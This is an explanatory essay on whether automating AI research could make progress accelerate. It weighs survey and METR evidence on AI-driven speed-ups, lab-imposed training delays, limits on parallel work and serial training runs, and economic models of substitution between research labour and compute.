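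METR designed its survey around this difference, asking both how much more value people produced with AI and how much faster they finished their tasks. The median reported speedup was 3x, well above the reported gains in value, probably because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR's example is an interactive dashboard that would take a long time to build by hand but isn't very important to the project.

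Even the value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, gave the lowest answers of any group. In METR's early-2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR was able to check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

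The fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff refers to output rather than value, and Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about risk. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, from spring 2026, puts the speed-up of research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

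### What eight times the code is worth

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to estimate how much more research an engineer does when code output rises eightfold. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that they divide their time sensibly. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other research work is 1, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

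The gain stays within about 3% of 2.8 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers quickly run out of useful things to code and move their time elsewhere, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI must have made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same rise.

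Kwa also derives a lower bound on σ from this. If the two kinds of work combined in fixed proportions, researchers could never write more than twice as much code as before. With σ at 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times faster, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

This is a useful addition to the thin evidence on σ because it comes from inside an AI lab, but it depends on a line of AI code being as good as a line people used to write. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If that ratio holds at Anthropic, useful code rose only about 4.4 times. A σ of 0.3 then requires coding to be about 20 times faster and take up about 11% of researchers' time, which isn't so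 implausible. The gain in research output also falls to about 2 times. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Progress also depends on compute, so it speeds up less than staff productivity does, but how much less is disputed. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the staff productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) interprets this as staff becoming about 40 times as productive, and argues that far less would be enough. It suggests about 5 times, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that comes to about 3.5.

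The last column of the next table shows what each view implies for the fourfold answer in Anthropic's survey, if labour has the same weight at every level.

| Staff gain needed to double overall progress | Whose estimate | Overall speed-up from a fourfold staff gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | Greenblatt, cited by Kwa | 2.1 |
| 5 times | Redwood Research | 1.8 |
| 8 times | AI Futures Project's model | 1.6 |
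| 40 times | Anthropic | 1.3 |

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times.

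A speed-up of 1.7 fits a requirement of 5 or 8 much better than one of 40. The comparison is rough, because staff probably gained more from AI by October than in March, and their March answers were probably too high. METR's measure also covers well-specified tasks, many with clear answers, the kind that models can practise with automatic feedback. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the best available evidence that progress won't soon hit a low ceiling, but outsiders can't examine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

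### Delays that a lab chooses

Approving a training run takes far less time than the run itself, unless a company decides to wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

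In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

A six-week delay to a training run can set a lab back by much less than six weeks, because the rest of the lab keeps working. At a threefold gain a year, algorithms become about 13% more efficient in six weeks, so the late run produces a slightly better model. The chips that would have trained it can run experiments in the meantime. The main loss is that researchers go without a better assistant for 42 days. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the lab loses 7 days, before counting the gains from better algorithms and extra experiments. If it would double the speed of research, the lab loses 21 days, so the estimate depends on how much each new model speeds up research.

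When a step is a full bottleneck, delaying it by a day delays the final result by a day. The AI Futures Project estimates that each day's delay to the start of training delays dangerous capabilities by only one to two hours. The start date is therefore only a weak bottleneck, at least for short delays. A two-year delay would probably have a much larger effect per day, because the lab would run out of things to learn from small models. Anthropic's delay gives it six weeks for security work, but everyone else gets hardly any more time to prepare, because dangerous capabilities arrive only slightly later.

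The 14-day wait would slow research more if progress accelerated. Suppose again that each new model makes research 20% faster. If a new model arrives every three months, the lab loses a little over two days of research each time, which slows it by under 3%. If one arrives every two weeks, researchers always work with the previous model and go 17% slower than they could. With a new model every week, they are two models behind and go 31% slower. This is the Baumol effect again, with an approval rule as the activity that doesn't speed up. The company can't end a chip shortage at will, but it can abolish the rule whenever it likes. It would be most tempted to do so when the wait was slowing it the most.

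## Work that must be done in sequence or coordinated

Some steps in research can't start until earlier ones have finished. Anthropic could drop its 14-day waiting rule, for example, but it would still have to wait for its training runs to finish. A very large workforce also needs some way to avoid doing the same work twice. A lab would face both problems even if it had plenty of chips, data and researchers.

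### How many researchers a project can absorb

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds this limit to the standard model of research. Trammell starts by comparing research with ordinary production. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them, since a second copy of an algorithm is worth almost nothing.

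The standard equation allows for some duplication through the exponent λ. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast (√1,000). The loss is large, but adding researchers can still speed up progress without limit. A million times as many would make progress a thousand times as fast.

Trammell finds this implausible when the numbers get large. In his example, 100 engineers would need a year to double a robot factory's productivity. With λ at 0.5, the standard equation implies that about 280 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. But engineers have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds, and a bigger team can't skip a round.

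Better tools can let more people work usefully at once. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let the engineers test many changes in parallel. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for all such means of dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results, including Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

In his model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them in parallel, which amounts to a σ of zero between the two. The table compares this with the standard equation, with λ at 0.5 in both. The limit of 100 times today's workforce is only an illustration.

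| Researchers, compared with today | Speed of progress, standard equation | Speed if a project can absorb only 100 times today's workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 10 |

Data on workforces up to 100 times today's would fit both models equally well. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that progress was limited more by a lack of researchers. If he is right, historical estimates of λ and r come from a period when limits on parallelization hardly mattered, and they can't show what would happen if automation multiplied the workforce by thousands within months.

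### Three cases for an explosion

Better technology would raise the limit of 100. Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how fast that happens. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit never matters and the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

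The standard equation can give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose again that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the workforce grows in proportion to A, and that each doubling of A multiplies the number of researchers a lab can usefully employ at once by 2^p. Once the limit applies, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(pλ−β), and progress accelerates only if p·r is above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5, and the results are:

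| p | Doublings of A before the pace of progress doubles |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.67 | Never, because the pace stays constant |
| 0.5 | Never, because the pace falls |

In the second row, progress still runs away, but it takes 2.5 times as long if it starts at the same pace. The condition on p has the same form as the earlier condition on how fast better algorithms add useful experiments, so in the long run the lower of the two exponents determines whether progress runs away.

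Estimates of r are therefore still useful, but less conclusive in Trammell's model than in the standard one. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, both models rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. If algorithms have improved faster, you also need to know how quickly research is becoming easier to do in parallel, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

### Training runs

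Trammell argues that AI research can't be done entirely in parallel, partly because experiments have "serial depth", meaning that part of the computation has to wait for earlier parts. In a training run, each step adjusts the parameters that the previous step produced. More chips let a lab process more text in each step, or run more experiments side by side, but the steps within a run still have to happen in order.

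A lab can't avoid working in sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that with today's storage, light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a memory that held them all.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the length of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. These runs can now take three months or more, and Epoch expected the growth to stop around 2027 at roughly nine months. A lab planning a longer run would do better to wait for better algorithms and chips. Run length is partly a choice, since labs have lengthened runs to get more computation out of their chips and could shorten them again.

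Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on this choice. Its central estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, as in the first row of the table above. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a lab must also halve the length of its training runs. One more doubling of efficiency allows this, because the lab can then train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of progress therefore doubles every six doublings instead of every five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

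This assumes that labs shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days, retraining causes a much longer delay. In one version of Forethought's toy model, software would reach infinity in about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If runs took 30 days, it would take 10 months with retraining.

The calculation also assumes that labs can spread training over enough chips. An algorithm that needs half as many steps shortens the run directly. If it needs the same number of steps but half the arithmetic in each, the lab has to finish each step in half the time to get the same speedup, and the chips may then spend most of that time exchanging results.

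AI agents have made a little progress in reducing the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents tried to train NanoGPT to a fixed quality in fewer steps. They could change only the training method and some settings. After about 10,000 runs, their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people. This 2% cut in serial depth came on a task that people had already worked on a lot, so it is weak evidence of how far frontier runs could shrink.

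### If the loop has a minimum length

The time each trip round the feedback loop takes has a large effect on the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "generation time" and shows that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The standard equation leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery made every researcher better at once.

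His illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the acceleration stops when the doublings reach that length. Computers then get faster at a steady rate of 16 times per year.

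A fixed generation time doesn't rule out acceleration. If each generation of AI improved on the last by a larger factor than the one before, growth would keep speeding up without reaching infinity. That would count as a software intelligence explosion under the definition used here. Ord also points out that progress can be dangerous without accelerating, since research that was ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year.

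Labs can shorten the loop by improving one model through post-training, the stage after the main training run, instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues list this and more efficient training as possible workarounds, but think it unclear how far either can go. An agent can also rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

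Smaller models train faster, though their results don't always carry over to large ones. Stopping bad runs early also saves time. If a lab tries ten ideas one after another and stops nine of them a tenth of the way through, the series takes as long as 1.9 full runs instead of 10. But the idea that works still needs its full run, and some ideas may look bad early on but do well later.

The loop can be much shorter in other fields. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a paper on using large groups of agents for research, mentions a run on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The run took four days and would have cost a customer several million dollars. The paper expects swarms to do best at first in fields such as pure mathematics with formal proofs, where a computer can check the result and nobody has to wait for a laboratory or a large computation.

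### Agents that repeat each other's work

Trammell's second reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Current agents often fail to make different plans.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a programming task in which an "Advisor" agent proposed three different jobs for three "Worker" agents, but the experimenters withheld its instructions. All three Workers then wrote code for the same small feature, and none improved the score. Later in the same run, two Workers submitted files that were identical apart from one label.

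In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, and on one of these it raised the average best score by 21% over a single agent. It brought no gain on the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model. Progress still levelled off when the agents could communicate, but on one task a team that periodically discarded its accumulated history ended 15% ahead of agents working separately. These results can't be turned into a value of λ because scores aren't rates of progress, and four agents are very few compared with the millions that a lab might run.

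Communication also takes effort. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a field in which researchers can advance knowledge only after catching up with the best existing work. With more researchers, the frontier moves more often, so each spends more time catching up. The share of effort that produces anything new is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so in a community of a million, only about one action in a thousand produces anything new. Total progress still rises with the square root of the number of researchers, which means a λ of 0.5. So duplication isn't the only reason λ might be low, and even perfect knowledge of what everyone else has done doesn't remove the problem.

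### What automation might change

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. If the workforce kept growing after that, it might reach the limit again.

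Better organisation already helps somewhat. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising AI agents trying to speed up code for graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced code that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from agents working independently. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared their experience but had no specialised roles did worse than agents with both. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled its own robot, tested its own idea and copied successful code from the others. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the search for a good way to control the robots.

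Identical copies tend to share mistakes, which is a drawback here too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can retrain AI systems far more easily than anyone can change a human brain, so he expects that AI teams could eventually think in more varied ways than human ones. AI models also presumably won't leave to found competitors, as human researchers sometimes do.

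Research can also speed up without more researchers. Faster chips shorten every step in a chain of computations. Better research taste helps too, and Trammell notes that AI systems could improve theirs much faster than people can. AI researchers can also work on parallelization technology, although that research faces the same limits as any other.

For these reasons, Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he doubts the usual evidence for it, especially the forecasts of when it would happen.

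### A test with growing numbers of agents

One proposed experiment would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what size agents start to repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Every group would have to start from the same point, because a group that began after the easy improvements were gone would look badly coordinated even if the real cause was a harder problem.

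The test would also need a rule for allocating chips. If each agent gets its own chips, the test measures how well the research can be divided. If every group gets the same number of chips regardless of its size, a large group may slow down because it can't run enough experiments to keep its agents busy. The result would then combine the limit on parallel work with the shortage of compute.

Existing experiments come close but don't settle the question. Prime Intellect's test had a fixed problem and a two-week period, but it didn't compare groups of different sizes. *AIRA_2* (2026) varied the number of agents and the time they had, and fitted a formula to the scores. The formula fits well, but it is built so that with enough agents the score approaches 100% however little time they have. Trammell rejects essentially this assumption, and a good fit at the sizes tested can't show whether the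 assumption holds for much larger groups.

Trammell's paper on the model suggests examining the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT training, which is easier. If each one helps by about the same amount whether or not the others are in place, different teams could have found them all at the same time. If some help only after others are in place, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger group could not have saved as much time.

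## Short-run and long-run substitution

Many inputs become easier to substitute over time, but the ceilings on automated research rest on the assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution, stays the same however long a lab has to adjust. When the price of petrol doubles, commuters can do little to cut their use that month, because their cars and their distance from work are fixed. Over ten years they can buy smaller cars or move closer to work, and carmakers can design more efficient engines.

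Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found this pattern in American data on fossil fuel. In the short run, businesses could hardly replace energy with capital or labour. Energy-saving technology improved much faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and they estimate that this response makes energy much easier to replace in the long run. If AI labs could respond to scarce experiment compute in the same way, a σ measured over a year or two would understate how easily they could eventually replace it.

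### An envelope of techniques

Charles Jones proposed an explanation for this pattern in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003), and published a later version as *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005). He treats a production technique as a recipe that needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions. In the short run a firm has to use the recipes it knows, so extra machines without extra workers add little. In the long run people invent recipes for other proportions, and σ depends on how hard those are to find.

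In the simplest version, a technique turns capital K and labour L into output

Y = min(b·K, a·L)

where a is the most each worker can produce with it and b is the most each unit of capital can produce. On its own, every such technique has a σ of zero.

Suppose an AI lab knows three ways of doing research. With full-size tests, one unit of progress takes one unit of cognitive labour and one of experiment compute. With small tests, it takes four times the labour and a quarter of the compute. If researchers predict most results and run very few experiments, it takes 16 times the labour and a sixteenth of the compute. The lab has one unit of compute, and its labour grows:

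| Cognitive labour | Full-size tests only | Small tests only | Mostly prediction | Best mix of the three | What σ = 1 implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 256 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

A lab that knows only full-size tests gains nothing from extra researchers, while one that knows all three techniques stays within 20% of the output a σ of 1 would give, until it has 256 times as much labour. Economists call the best output available at each mix of inputs the "envelope" of the techniques. The envelope flattens in the last row because the lab has no fourth technique.

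I chose those numbers to fall neatly in line, and real techniques needn't. Jones's main result is a condition under which they do. He supposes that inventors draw a and b at random, independently of each other, from Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, doubling the quality you ask for always makes it rarer by the same factor, say 2^u for a and 2^v for b. After N draws, the best combinations lie roughly where a^u · b^v = N. Since a is Y/L and b is Y/K on that frontier, this becomes

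Y = N^(1/(u+v)) · K^(v/(u+v)) · L^(u/(u+v))

which is a Cobb-Douglas function, with a σ of 1. Jones checked this by simulating 300 techniques with u at 4 and v at 2. The formula gives capital a weight of a third, and the simulation gave 0.336.

The exact value of 1 depends on the Pareto assumption. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, note that other distributions of ideas can lead to a different long-run σ. In their model, firms choose from a range of available technologies and face switching costs. The long-run σ is always higher than the short-run σ, by an amount that depends on the shape of that range.

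### Factories and electric motors

The electrification of American factories shows how long such a change can take. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

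Cheaper power by itself saved manufacturers very little. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved under 1% of the total. Manufacturers gained much more once every machine had its own motor and they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. In 1901, an engineering professor summarised reports of 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers, though these reports may well have come from the firms that did best.

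Giving each machine its own motor often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the whole group with one motor. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. If AI reasoning cost very little, a lab might similarly use a great deal of it to avoid running a few experiments.

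David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the long delay in electrifying factories mostly to old factories that still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percentage points a year faster.

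Electricity was not the only reason firms reorganised. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright also found that output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together in the same industries. If firms had only been replacing workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen. The history is therefore good evidence about how slowly firms reorganise, but weaker evidence about the size of σ.

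### Estimates over longer periods

Davidson's note for Forethought relies on Jones's account and on the claim that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones. The evidence is less direct for capital and labour than for energy. American income per person has grown at a steady rate for well over a century, and capital's share of income has stayed fairly constant, even though machines kept getting cheaper. If σ had been below 1 and machines had simply improved faster than workers, capital's share should have fallen.

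But a constant share is also compatible with a σ below 1. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain that when labour is the scarce input, inventors profit most from making labour more productive, which can hold the shares steady. They put today's σ between capital and labour at no more than 1. Jones (2003) doubted this explanation because falling equipment prices suggest that machines improve too. In 2005 he showed that the Pareto assumption leads to both a long-run σ of 1 and technology that makes labour more productive.

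The two explanations have similar implications for an AI lab, since in both, people invent ways around the scarce input. But neither implies that this happens quickly. Technology that raises the productivity of labour has improved by only about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

Other evidence suggests that the short run can last for decades. Capital's share of income in France, Germany, Italy and Spain rose from about 32% to 40% after the early 1980s. Jones attributes such movements to a low σ in the short run, before firms have switched to techniques that suit the new mix of inputs.

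Gechert and colleagues found that studies comparing countries report higher values of σ than other studies. They treat this as a flaw and correct for it, among other things, to get an average of 0.3. However, countries have had generations to adapt their techniques to local wages, so part of the difference could be long-run substitution. The American plants that Oberfield and Raval studied also faced lasting differences in wages, yet their σ was only about 0.3 to 0.5. But those plants all had access to the same techniques, so the comparison leaves out any new techniques people might invent if labour became scarcer everywhere.

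### When researchers outnumber the chips

If a lab's workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold, most of the new researchers would have no chips to run experiments on, so research would speed up only a little. The lab would also still be using methods developed when researchers' time was expensive and compute was growing fast. For example, a researcher who is unsure whether an idea works will often run an experiment, because that costs less than a week of careful thought.

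A lab with abundant automated analysis could instead put a year's worth of it into planning a single run, write down what each result would mean before starting, and stop the run as soon as the answer was clear. It could also search the records of old experiments for answers before running new ones.

Better experimental designs would also save compute. Suppose a lab wants to test seven changes to a model, and results are noisy enough that it needs four runs with each change and four without. Testing the changes one at a time against a shared set of unchanged runs takes 32 runs. A standard statistical design combines the changes so that each is present in four of just eight runs, which gives the same precision with a quarter of the compute. This works only if the changes don't affect one another much. Improvements to language models overlap, so the real saving would be smaller.

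Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise research in this way within "days or weeks", whereas human industries took years or decades. The measured σ would then be close to 1 almost from the start. He therefore takes values near 1 as seriously as the lower estimates from economics.

Factories took about 45 years to electrify, and doing the same in two weeks would be about 1,200 times as fast. Much of what delayed the factories wouldn't delay an AI lab. A lab can use the same chips for large or small experiments, so it has no old building to write off, and AI systems could write the new software in days. But by Amdahl's law, if even 1% of those 45 years went on things that faster thinking can't speed up, the change would still take more than five months.

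AI labs use large runs to check whether a new method works. To find out whether small tests can predict how a new kind of algorithm behaves at scale, a lab has to run at least a few of them at scale. If that takes three successive 30-day rounds, the lab needs three months however fast its researchers think. Davidson's "days or weeks" is therefore plausible for techniques that labs already know but rarely bother to use, such as careful experimental designs, but less plausible for untested techniques.

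### Is one good route enough?

Davidson lists his reasons for doubting the compute bottleneck roughly from least to most important, and the last is what he calls a "strongest link" argument. A CES function with σ below 1 describes work in which every input is essential. But there may be several separate routes to much better AI, and a lab needs only one to work. He mentions extrapolating from small experiments, designing better experiments, improving the software around a model, and using models to produce data for further training. Each route has its own σ, and labs would end up taking the one that makes the best use of abundant cognitive labor.

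A route to progress that matters little today could matter a lot later. Suppose that 95% of a lab's progress comes from work with a σ of 0.71, which can never go more than 5.7 times as fast on fixed compute, and 5% comes from a route with a σ of 1. Suppose also that both put equal weights on labour and compute. If labour on both grows a thousandfold, overall progress is about 6 times as fast, and the minor route supplies a quarter of it. If labour grows a millionfold, progress is about 55 times as fast, and the minor route supplies nine-tenths of it.

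This calculation adds the routes together, so it assumes that progress on one can substitute for progress on another. If better software around a model is useful only when the model improves, the routes are complements, and slow progress on one limits the gains from the others.

The routes may also fail together. If four routes each have a 30% chance of escaping the compute limit, the chance that at least one does is 76% if they are independent and 30% if they all depend on the same condition. Extrapolating from small experiments and designing better ones both depend heavily on whether small experiments are informative about large models, so the chance is probably in between.

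Even without a ceiling, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson thinks the returns to AI research are comfortably high enough for an explosion if σ is 1, but with equal weights r would have to be above 2, which is higher than most published estimates.

### Searching for techniques on fixed compute

In Jones's simulation of a growing economy, the number of known techniques rises at a constant rate. But a lab has to find its techniques by doing research, and that research may also need experiments. Under Jones's distribution, a lab has to try 10^v times as many techniques to find one that gets ten times as much progress from each chip as the best one so far. If v is 2, a lab that has tried a thousand techniques would have to try a hundred thousand.

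If testing each candidate takes the same amount of compute, the search would take about 99 times as long as all the earlier testing. AI researchers could shorten it by rejecting bad candidates without running them. To finish in the time the first thousand took, they would have to reject 99 in every 100 without rejecting the one that works. The result depends heavily on v, since a v of 1 would require only ten times as many candidates. Jones used 2 to illustrate his formula and 2.5 for the growing economy, and I know of no estimate for research methods.

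A Pareto distribution also has no upper limit, so there is always a better technique to find. In research, there may be a limit to how much progress any technique can get from a chip, if some properties of large models can only be revealed by large training runs. The envelope would then look like a σ of 1 for a while before going flat, as in the last row of the table, and a lab that measured σ early on would not detect the limit.

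The past decade's methods are weak evidence of how many techniques could work with very little compute per researcher. Labs had little reason to look for such techniques, just as they had little reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale, so there may be many or only a few left to find.

### Doing experiments by thinking

In Davidson's toy case, AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which would remove the limit altogether. He accepts that this isn't feasible, but uses it to argue that a σ below 1 can't be right in the absolute limit.

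Using a language model to imitate a chip's arithmetic is far from feasible, even by a rough estimate. Suppose the model does a trillion calculations to produce one token and needs ten tokens to work out one multiplication. Imitating a single calculation then takes ten trillion calculations. A modern chip does about 10^15 calculations a second, so ten million chips running the model would need more than eleven days to imitate what one chip does in one second.

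Thinking can save compute when it gives the answer without reproducing the whole calculation. For example, models predicted the scores of experiments in TasteVal, the benchmark of research taste. But the models had already seen results from similar experiments, and predictions are likely to be worst for experiments unlike any a lab has run before.

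## When the unautomated share of research keeps shrinking

When AI does 90% of a lab's tasks, the 10% left to people limits the lab's speed. That limit rises as AI takes over more of those tasks, and progress could keep accelerating if the limit rises fast enough.

### Automating a constant fraction each year

Aghion and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the number of researchers stays the same, σ is below 1, and machines take over the same fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. If that fraction is half, people do half of the tasks after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, so the number of researchers on each remaining task doubles every year. Research effort is proportional to (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where 1−α is the share of tasks people still do, so with σ at 0.5 it quadruples every year.

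This has the same effect as a research staff that grows by a steady percentage forever. If the human share of tasks shrinks at a rate q and the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technology grows at the rate

r · (q/(1−σ) + n)

With r at 1, σ at 0.5 and a constant staff, technology grows about 2% a year if the human share shrinks by 1% a year, and about 10% if it shrinks by 5%. In both cases growth is steady. It accelerates only if the rate at which the human share shrinks, q, keeps rising.

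The Baumol effect still appears in the costs. In one simulation of the whole economy, machines end up doing nearly every task but account for only about a third of income. The rest goes to people, whose tasks remain essential while everything else gets cheap. An AI lab could similarly spend most of its budget on staff who do 1% of the tasks.

The model doesn't explain why automation should continue at a constant pace. In their slides, Aghion and colleagues concede that it happens at "just the right rate" by assumption. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers one possible reason. In its model, machines get better at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks are complements, firms put extra machines on the tasks with little data because those tasks hold back the rest, which keeps automation going.

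Machines also have to become more plentiful relative to researchers. If human tasks are automated faster than the number of machines per researcher can grow to match, machines become the scarce input and their supply determines how fast research advances. An economy can build more machines every year, but a lab with a fixed stock of chips has to get more work out of each chip.

### Research sectors that feed one another

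*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI. A second, economic feedback loop arises because higher output pays for more research and computing power. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh the fact that ideas get harder to find.

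Whether they are strong enough depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the work, the same four economists report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for a growth explosion, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate.

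The 13% looks surprisingly low. In an economy with only one kind of research, AI would have to take over about two-thirds of the human tasks to cause an explosion, by the formula that Aghion and colleagues derive for a σ of 1. This calculation assumes an r of a third, the value Jones and Tonetti use, and that machines start out doing a third of the work in ordinary production and none in research. Separating out hardware research lowers the threshold, because chips have met much weaker diminishing returns than other technologies. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward an explosion as automating one in final goods production.

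In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This isn't a software intelligence explosion in the sense used here, because the stock of chips keeps growing and higher output helps pay for it.

The 13%, the 8% and the six years are all calculated with σ set to 1, which means slow human tasks can't hold back the rest. Autor's objection that the model removes bottlenecks "by construction" therefore applies to all three. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, and add that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to explode.

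They argue separately that bottlenecks don't rule out an explosion if automation is fast enough. When σ is below 1, each 1% increase in the number of AI workers adds less to output than the last, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". Automation offsets this if it gives AI workers new tasks quickly enough.

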